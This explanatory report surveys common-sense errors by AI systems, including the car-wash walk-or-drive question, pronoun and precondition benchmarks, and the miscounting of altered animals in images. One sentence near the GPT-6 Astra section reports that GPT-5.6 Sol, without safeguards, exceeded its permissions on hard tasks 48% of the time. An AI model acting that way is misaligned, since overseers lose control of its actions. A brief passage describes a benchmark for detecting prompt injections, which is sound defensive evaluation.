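# Common-sense errors that machines make and people notice

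## What a common-sense error is, and the forms it takes

A common-sense error is a result from an automated system that conflicts with everyday knowledge most adults have. For example, a recipe app might scan a smudged cookbook page and list 200 cups of flour for a cake. Most people would notice the mistake, even if they had never baked. Chatbots, image recognisers, speech transcribers, document scanners and government databases all make such errors, for very different technical reasons, but people find them in much the same way. They compare the material in front of them with what they already know about the world, and they need no training or second source to do it.

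Two other failures look similar, but an ordinary adult could not spot them from the output alone. One is an error that takes expertise to notice, such as a drug dose that only a pharmacist would question, which may be far more dangerous than the flour mistake. The other is a false but plausible answer, as when a chatbot tells a customer that a shop closes at six and she arrives to find that it closed at five. A common-sense error also differs from an implausible output, which is a result that is unlikely or impossible given what people generally know about the world or the situation. An implausible output is a reason to check, but sometimes it turns out to be right, since a large bakery may well use 200 cups of flour.

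This definition depends on the phrase "most adults", and people agree less than one might expect. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) drew on the judgments of 2,046 people about 4,407 statements. Of the 21 who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. The paper also cites audits of common-sense tests in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. It therefore treats common sense as the beliefs that members of a community share, which makes it a matter of degree. In this report, a mistake counts as a common-sense error only if it goes against knowledge that nearly everyone shares, like the fact that nobody can fetch something from a house he cannot enter.

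That knowledge is also very broad. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe common-sense reasoning as a body of background knowledge about objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, norms and likely consequences, and not as a single skill. A system can go wrong anywhere in it. Six kinds of error cover most of the ground:

- Missing a hidden precondition, an unstated fact that must hold for an action to achieve its goal. An assistant tells a man locked out of his house to fetch the spare key from the kitchen drawer.
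- Reporting the typical instead of the actual. A captioning program describes a photograph of a blue banana as a yellow banana.
- Substituting a look-alike. Handwriting software reads "lemons" on a shopping list as "demons".
- Taking fiction or background noise for fact. A smart speaker orders a pizza because a character in a film asked for one.
- Judging an object without its situation. A car brakes hard on the motorway for a stop sign printed on the back of a lorry.
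- Reading a missing record as an event. A gym's computer finds no exit swipe for a member and concludes that she has been exercising for nine days.

The kinds overlap; the recipe app, for example, probably misread a smudge as two zeros. They also differ in what a person needs in order to notice them. A reader can tell that nine days in the gym is absurd without checking anything else, but has to see the photograph to notice anything wrong with the yellow banana caption.

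### How the systems work, and how people check and score them

The gym's computer follows a rule that a programmer wrote, but most of the other systems in the list are trained models. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, a program feeds the function an example, compares the output with the desired one (for a language model, the next word of a text), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the outputs fit the examples well on average.

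The fitted numbers then encode a prior, which is how strongly the system favors each answer before it examines the case at hand. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 bananas in the training photographs were yellow, and that a blurred new photograph is 20 times as likely to come from a blue banana as from a yellow one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with new evidence, starts from odds of 999 to 1 for yellow and divides them by 20. The result is about 50 to 1 for yellow, which makes yellow a good guess even though this particular banana is blue. Trained models rarely do this calculation explicitly, but strong regularities in their examples can bias their answers in the same way.

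A system that looks for something can make two kinds of error. A smoke detector that sounds over burnt toast gives a false alarm, and one that stays silent during a fire gives a miss. The designer affects how many of each occur by choosing the threshold for raising the alarm. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. One task was to spot "prompt injections", passages that contain hidden instructions to a chatbot. With the threshold set at a probability of 50%, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half of the injections. It had ranked the passages almost perfectly by risk, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

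An output can be checked in two ways before anyone acts on it. In human review, a person examines it. Automated verification uses a rule, another data source, a second model or a proof checker. For example, a rule capping the flour in any home recipe at 20 cups would have caught the error in the cake recipe. Human review is prone to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have led them to reject it.

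Comparing machines with people requires a human baseline, the score people reach on the same items under stated conditions, and those conditions matter a good deal. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), four people independently answered each of 315 elementary questions with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or chatbot, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped ambiguous questions and any that fewer than three of the four volunteers had solved. On the remaining 136 questions, 90.8% of the answers had been right, and either figure could be reported as "human performance".

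### From the frame problem to WinoGrande

Everyday knowledge has been a problem for artificial intelligence research almost from the start. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy achieves its goal. This approach runs into the frame problem, which is that a logical description of an action must cover everything the action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes. If a robot's only rule about carrying a cup to the table is that it changes the cup's position, the robot can't infer that the cup is still blue or that the front door is still shut. Someone has to add those statements too. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, that could mean up to 100,000 statements, nearly all about facts that an action doesn't change.

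A related difficulty, the qualification problem, concerns what must be true before an action can succeed. The cup must not be glued down, the table must still be there, and the list has no natural end. People manage without such a list. Writing everyday knowledge down by hand did not solve the problem. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* mentions that Cyc, a vast project of this kind, drew harsh criticism for modest results at great expense.

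Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to measure common sense in machines. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In Levesque's best-known pair, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and "it" refers to the trophy. The second sentence has "small" instead of "large," and "it" refers to the suitcase.

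The test shows one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, and asks what the pronoun refers to. Any clue outside the changed word suggests the same answer for both sentences, so a system that relies on it will be right half the time. The rules also exclude pairs that can be solved by word association, such as a sentence about whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

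In a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance on Winograd schemas. Three years later, the best system reached 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports this result but concludes that solving the schemas is not a proxy for common-sense reasoning. This concession is more credible because Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned him by email in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without advancing machine understanding.

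In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove questions that a machine could answer from patterns in the wording. They paid crowd workers to write about 77,000 questions in Winograd's style and kept about 53,000 that other workers found solvable and unambiguous. They then applied an automatic filter. A language model turned each question into a list of numbers, and 64 simple classifiers, trained on random portions of the data, predicted the answer from those numbers alone. If they were right at least three-quarters of the time, the filter could discard the question, on the reasoning that such simple classifiers must be relying on a pattern in the wording. In one such pattern, a question containing a positive word had the more positive option as its answer.

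On the remaining 12,282 questions, the best system at the time scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many questions it had trained on. People scored 94%, but that figure is a majority vote of three crowd workers, which overstates how well one person does. Three people who are each right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, reach 94% by voting (3 × 0.85² − 2 × 0.85³). After training on WinoGrande, the same system also scored 90.1% on the original set of Winograd schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues were cautious about this result because it could mean either that the model had learned something general or that the older test was full of shortcuts.

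### Where models stand in 2026

Most of the gap on WinoGrande has since closed. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 87.5%. In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues measured 91.4% for Jev with no worked examples in the prompt. The open model Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran without step-by-step reasoning, scored 15.1 points lower. The questions have been public for years, and Deußer and colleagues could not rule out that Jev's training data contained them.

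Something similar has happened on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about space, time and social life, including some trick questions. Its website has struck out the claim that people outperform every tested model. The website Tabbit reports a score of 86.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, against a human baseline of 83.7%. That baseline comes from just nine people, who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page.

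A model with a high average score can still be unreliable. In the final set of 544 questions from Kelly and colleagues, the five leading models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also measured how often a model gets all 16 attempts right when given four versions of a problem four times each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, drops from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the figures do not measure how often models make errors in daily use, but they show how occasional errors add up for anyone who relies on a model repeatedly. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had responded to the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

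Pictures are still harder for models than text. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) assembled 522 questions about photographs and video clips that call for an everyday inference, and left out any that needed expertise or that a close-up of the image would settle. Twenty people scored 93.1%. Of 25 vision language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 53.6%; GPT-6.2 Astra was not among them. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more books would fit on a pictured library shelf with visible gaps. Three leading models answered on every attempt that there was too little space.

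People also make mistakes on such questions, but not on the same kinds as models. Kelly and colleagues' volunteers did worst on calculation and logic and best on questions about images, while the order was reversed for the models. Three of four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about a historical event that never took place. Because of these differences, a model that succeeds on one kind of question may still fail on another that people find easier.

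There is also direct evidence against that inference. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models on WinoGrande, three similar tests and eight more realistic tasks. They checked whether the test scores helped predict the task results better than a model's size and general ability did alone. The scores helped most clearly with two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether the events in a short story are physically possible. They helped little with sarcasm. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and came from older families, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

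Another explanation is that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short questions, such as whether someone whose internet is down should google a fix or phone the provider. The best model, from early 2026, scored 80.3%. The models averaged 40% on questions with a hidden physical precondition, such as the well-known one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Tang argues that the models would readily state the missing fact if asked. The study has no formal human baseline, so it does not measure how easy people find the questions.

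All of these scores come from models that answer questions. Nobody gives such tests to the software in an office scanner or the rule that matches two government databases, and improving language models does not by itself correct either one.

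## The car-wash question: chatbots that forget the car

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all advised him to walk. The short distance stands out, and for most errands it is a good reason to walk, but this errand has a requirement the question doesn't mention, which is that the car has to be at the car wash.

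The post spread quickly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments. According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, most people who reacted either took the answers as evidence that chatbots aren't intelligent or blamed an unclear question.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

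Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to many language models, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich made each model pick "drive" or "walk" and explain the choice. On a single try, 11 models picked "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five picked "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did.

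Even ten tries leave some room for luck, since a model that is right 80% of the time will get ten in a row about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A single try is far less informative. Perplexity's Sonar was among the 11 models that got it right at first, but its explanation had nothing to do with needing the car at the wash. The explanation was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, so driving 50 metres is cleaner. In all ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but picked "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer, with an answer that mentioned driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but it still recommended walking.

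Many readers objected that people would fail too. To find out, Opper had Rapidata, a firm that collects quick judgments from large numbers of people, show the question and the same two options to 10,000 participants, and 71.5% chose "drive". By the figures in Wunderlich's table, seven models did better and 46 did worse, although one of the 46, GPT-5, was about level, with seven right answers out of ten.

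That score is surprisingly low for a common-sense question, and commenters in a Hacker News thread about the results, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (2026), gave several reasons to distrust it. Nobody had screened out participants who press the first button they see or asked participants for their reasons. The question also leaves out where the car is, and if it is already at the car wash, its owner can walk there. A few commenters thought the only sensible reply was "what do you mean?", which the two buttons did not allow.

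Careless clicking probably can't explain the whole shortfall. If everyone who read the question chose "drive" and everyone else pressed a button at random, 57% of participants would have to have pressed at random, since only half of them would hit "walk" by chance and 28.5% of all participants chose it. Some people probably read the question and still answered "walk", perhaps because they pictured the car elsewhere or because the short distance misled them too. The 71.5% therefore shows how people respond to an odd question with two buttons and no follow-up, and is a poor estimate of how many people know that a car wash needs a car.

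Many chatbots can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, a setting usually called "thinking". Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, attributed most failures to smaller models or to larger ones with thinking switched off. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by Christopher Horrocks, partly supports him. Between March and May 2026, Horrocks put a similar question to chatbots from 12 model families, mostly in the chat windows that ordinary subscribers use, and 34 of the 89 answers were wrong. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and all but 5.4 passed with it on.

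Thinking did not always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. It passed when Horrocks retested it in May. Because he counted only the first answer in each new chat, a single pass or failure may be due to chance.

### How distance changes the answer

A right answer to the car-wash question is harder to interpret than a wrong one. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to answer that way whenever the choice is between walking and driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Model Says Walk*. They started with seven open-weight models, whose fitted numbers anyone can download. With such models, researchers can directly read the probability of each possible answer.

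After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probability that the next word would be "walk" with the probability that it would be "drive". Their score is the logarithm of the ratio:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is above zero when the model favors walking and below zero when it favors driving. Li and colleagues computed it for a car wash and a coffee shop, each at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Someone who wants coffee should walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one, but someone who wants a clean car should drive at any distance. If the hidden precondition determined the answer, the car-wash score would therefore be below zero at every distance.

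In all seven models, the car-wash score instead fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score. The precondition lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, which the researchers call δ:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance. On average, δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. For example, at 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. That means it rated walking about 4,400 times as likely as driving for coffee, and about 130 times as likely for the car wash. The purpose of the trip made a large difference, but the model still favored walking to the car wash. Its preference for walking weakened as the distance grew. At 2 kilometres it favored driving to the car wash, and at 5 kilometres it switched to driving for coffee too.

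Six of the seven models favored walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favored driving in all six and would have had a perfect score on an ordinary test. But how likely it rated walking to the car wash also fell with distance, and its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it rated walking only about two and a half times as likely as driving, so a modest shift was enough to change its answer to driving.

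Li and colleagues' sweeps measure which word a model favors immediately after "Final:", and that can differ from the answer it gives in a full reply. For example, GPT-OSS-120B picked "drive" only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, where models had to write an explanation. The sweeps are good evidence that distance and purpose both affect the answer, but weaker evidence of what a user would read.

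The researchers also varied the price at a cheap shop that could not do the job and the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the precondition again had related shapes, but here the precondition usually lowered the score so far that most models chose correctly at every price or distance. So a model can be right about nearly all errands of one kind and wrong about another, depending on how strong the cue is compared with the shift caused by the precondition.

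### Paired questions

To find out how far the problem extends beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark or HOB, and ran them on 14 models. The prompts hide five kinds of precondition:

- An object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- The chosen means has to be able to do the job, and nobody can carry a sofa home on foot.
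- Some other condition has to hold, such as having sound tyres before driving off.
- The place has to offer the service, and a petrol station may not repair tyres.
- The timing or the order of steps has to work, which it doesn't if the shop is closed.

The models averaged 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four kinds. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy was also lower when the cue was strong, as with a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door (70.0%), than when it was weak (84.3%).

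HOB also contains rewritten scenarios in which the precondition no longer applies. In one, the car wash is still five minutes away, but the person wants to pick up a gift card from the counter, so the right answer changes from "drive" to "walk". A model that simply favors driving will get the original question right and this one wrong. Accuracy averaged 73.9% on the rewritten scenarios and 84.2% on the originals, which suggests that some of the right answers came from a general preference for one option.

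The comparison is imperfect, however, because the original mentions a road trip and the rewritten version a friend's birthday, so a model might respond to something other than the precondition. Another model also graded the answers, and its grades are less reliable on the rewritten scenarios.

For a better comparison, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the best action and the edit reversed it. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 qualified, which was Li and colleagues' target. The scenario based on the car-wash question failed the human checks even after a rewrite, so it is not in the set. The published log does not give the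 criterion it failed, but the result lends some support to the commenters who found the question ambiguous.

CORE-100 offers two actions in each scenario. One is the action that the precondition calls for, such as driving, and the other is the one that the cue suggests, such as walking. Let p(active) be the share of a model's answers that choose driving when the precondition applies, and p(removed) the share that still choose driving when it does not. The difference is the model's selectivity:

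S = p(active) − p(removed)

A perfect model has a selectivity of S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin has S = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the action that the precondition calls for in 91.6% of its answers when the precondition applied and in 30.6% when it did not, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. An ordinary test would include only the questions where the precondition applies, and GPT-5.4 would score about 92%. Its accuracy over both sets of questions is 80.5%, the average of 91.6% and 69.4% (100% − 30.6%).

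Each of ten models answered every version seven times, in July 2026:

| Model | p(active) | p(removed) | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
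| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models acted on an absent precondition more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real one, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it ranks fourth in selectivity because it often chose the same action after the edit removed the precondition.

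Selectivity counts both mistakes equally, though one may be worse in practice. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card only wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks there to wash a car has to go back for it. For a user who only wants advice that works, p(active) can matter more than the overall ranking.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is also biased upward, because the same ratings decided which scenarios went into the test. If the raters disagreed about a scenario, the researchers rewrote it or dropped it, so the disagreement never lowered the human score. Scenarios were not screened this way for the models. The raters also saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had judged in an earlier round. Their selectivity was 0.80 on the scenarios that qualified in the first round, and 0.95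 and 0.93 on those from the two later rounds. A fair baseline would need new people whose ratings had not been used to choose the scenarios, and they would probably score lower.

The original problem also appeared in CORE-100. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of precondition. They recommended driving in only 46% of answers when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on every such question, while GPT-5.4 was right on 47% and Llama 4 Scout on 28%. These percentages are rough because the set has only 16 such scenarios.

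### Facts that models have but do not use

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, as Tang does in *BrainBench*, that models usually have the relevant fact but fail to apply it. Their test, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests for a plan or calculation that cannot work. One asks how many trips a worker will need to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel. Another asks how much change a shopper will get after paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. The requests contain six numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating. To pass, the model has to point out the problem without then supplying the plan or calculation.

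Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests, and eight models scored below 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that cause failures. The researchers tested candidate requests on four strong models, kept those that produced a failure, and rewrote many in which a model had avoided the trap. The top of the ranking also calls for some caution, because Claude Opus 4.7 helped write the requests and judged the trial answers while the test was being built.

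In many of the failures, the model mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44% of all requests. For four models, Wu and colleagues went back to these cases, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only about the fact itself, such as whether an open funnel can carry sand. The models then answered satisfactorily in 90% to 97% of cases.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the models had already mentioned the problem in every one of these cases. The researchers did not repeat the exercise for requests where the model raised no objection, which were far more common for some models. DeepSeek R1, for example, noticed the problem but complied in 16.1% of requests, and never raised it in 59.7%.

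Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question in all 20 of Jo's trials without special instructions. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The follow-up question nearly reveals the answer, but it adds no new fact about cars. Li and colleagues tried stating the precondition, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from about 80% to 97%. A clause of similar length about the couch's light gray cover made no difference, so the gain came from the content rather than the extra words.

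Together, these results fit Tang's view, but they don't show that it holds for every failure. Having a fact available is also of little use to someone who doesn't know to ask about it.

### Prompts that seem to cure the error

The right instructions might be enough to make a model use a fact it already has. Jo tested this after noticing that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, had answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". InterviewMate's instructions include STAR, a four-step method for answering interview questions: situation, task, action and result. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

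With no instructions, the model was never right, and telling it to act as an expert adviser did not help. Adding the STAR steps raised its score to 85%. Telling it about the user instead, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to only 30%. With all of these and some further background, it was right every time.

The answers suggest why STAR worked. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, but wrote about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so once it has written that the car needs to get to the car wash, it is much more likely to conclude "drive".

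The improvement was fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given only the short STAR instructions, the model was right in all 100 tries. Jo then put the same four steps inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

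One of the added lines was an instruction to "lead with specifics". Jo thinks this made the model commit to an answer before working through the steps. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of that line, because the long instructions differed from the short ones in many ways and Jo did not test them with the line removed.

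None of these trials included an errand for which walking was the right answer, so an instruction that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have appeared to fix the problem completely. Wu and colleagues' test of prompts on SaliTrap has the same gap. When they told models to check first whether the task was physically possible, GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so an instruction that made a model object to everything would have scored at least as well.

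Li and colleagues therefore tested prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. They told each of four models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. After a statistical correction for testing 12 combinations of model and prompt, the only reliable gain came from telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, which raised its selectivity by 0.041. Half of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

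Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed p(active) but raised p(removed) by 0.049, so the model acted more often on preconditions that did not exist. The same instruction had seemed to help on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but on the questions with a real precondition it fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

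A fourth prompt did more harm. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, and then to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1's selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53, because in many scenarios it now behaved as if a missing precondition still applied. p(active) barely changed, so a test containing only questions like the original car-wash one would have missed the drop.

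These results do not contradict Jo's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on a single question, whereas the four models in the paired test already got between 87% and 100% of the active versions right and had less to gain. The instruction most similar to STAR, breaking the goal into steps, was also the one that helped DeepSeek R1, although it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056. An instruction could fix the car-wash question without making a model better at telling when a precondition applies. To rule that out, someone would have to try Jo's instructions on the gift-card question too.

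### Results for newer models

The original wording is no longer a useful test, because models may have learned the answer from the discussion about it. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said people can't use the viral examples anymore because "it's been learned." In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of six models, all six chose "drive". Sonar Pro's answer referred to the "car wash test" by name and mentioned that most models fail it.

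GPT-5.4 was also among the six. But in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which worded the problem differently, it recommended a five-minute walk to the car wash for the exercise and the fuel savings. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose driving. Each model's result is a single vote, but GPT-5.4's failure fits its low score on the CORE-100 questions about objects that have to be at the destination.

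The CORE-100 results date from July 2026, before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", the ability that Danilevsky thinks the car-wash question tests. The evaluation described in support instead tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

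The still newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions correctly on a single try, which is indirect evidence of progress. A score that high makes frequent failures on simple errands less likely, but it does not show whether the remaining mistakes come from overlooking real preconditions or from assuming ones that don't exist. To find out, the newest models would have to be tested on both the car-wash question and the gift-card question.

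## The five-legged dog: models that report what is usual instead of what is shown

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash overlooks something the question doesn't mention, and vision language models make a related error about things in plain view. When researchers showed five leading 2025 models pictures of animals with an extra leg and asked how many legs there were, the models were right 2.1% of the time and nearly always gave the usual number.

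A picture of a five-legged dog is a counterfactual image, one altered so that a familiar thing has an unfamiliar feature. A model can answer a question about how many legs the dog has by counting them, or by recognising a dog and recalling that dogs have four. Both methods give the same answer for an ordinary photograph, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The altered picture can show this because the two methods give different answers.

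The result comes from *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). Earlier tests had often put a misleading statement in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their test, VLMBias, covers animals, brand logos, national flags, chess pieces, game boards and optical illusions, each with a small change, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe or a missing row on a chessboard. The researchers also drew grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbors.

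In an initial check with unaltered pictures of the familiar versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual count or the well-known answer. The 17.05% somewhat overstates their performance because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about what guessing would give. The average over the other six subjects is 11.4%.

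When Vo and colleagues removed the background around the altered feature, accuracy rose by 21 points to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. A shoe or a car around a logo apparently makes the familiar answer more likely. But the researchers redrew the pictures of flags and boards, which could also have made them easier to count and may explain some of the gain.

### Sixteen models and 554 pairs of pictures

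Some VLMBias questions are hard for reasons unrelated to habit. A Go board normally has 19 lines each way, and a model that misses a twentieth may just be bad at counting to 20. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) therefore kept most of the numbers small. They used a Google image generator to make an ordinary picture, then had it change only the number of one feature. People checked every pair and rejected any in which the change was unclear. The final 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, including a car with six wheels, a parrot with four legs and Hello Kitty with one eye.

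The four options for each question were the number shown, the usual number and two others. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%, and every one did worse on the altered pictures.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google.

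The human scores are majority votes of 25 people, so they overstate how well one person does, as the human score on WinoGrande does. Before the task, participants had to pass a trial with ten pictures, six of them altered. This removed careless people, but it also warned everyone else that strange pictures were coming, a warning the models did not get.

Vo and colleagues give a better estimate for individuals. They showed 78 people pictures of animals for a fixed time and asked how many legs each animal had. With two seconds to look, participants answered correctly for 93.8% of the altered animals. With a fifth of a second, they were correct for only half, and 34% of their answers were the usual number. People therefore make the same error as the models when they only have time for a glance, but unlike the models, they can correct it with a second or two to look.

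The models' accuracy also varied widely by subject, averaging 82% on altered buildings but only 20% on insects and other crawling creatures, where 73% of their answers were the usual count. They were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases where the researchers had removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs, and in 22% to 36% of cases where they had added something, such as two extra tails.

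### Habit or inability to count

A wrong count can mean that a model relied on the usual number or that it cannot count. Alzahrani and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by looking at which wrong answers the models chose. If the models were miscounting, about a third of their errors should fall on each of the three wrong options, but 77% of the errors were the usual count.

That is strong evidence that the usual count influences the answer, but it does not prove that the models could have counted correctly. Someone who can't make out a dog's legs in the dark will also say "four", and will usually be right. A model that cannot count would produce the same pattern if it gave the usual number whenever the count was uncertain. To rule this out, researchers need evidence that the model had the correct number available.

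Vo and colleagues looked for such evidence inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Like many vision language models, it has an encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers and a language model that uses those numbers to write the answer. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the encoder's numbers, and it classified 95.3% of new pictures correctly. The full model got only 49.7% right, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's numbers therefore contained the information needed to tell the pictures apart, but the model's answers did not reflect it.

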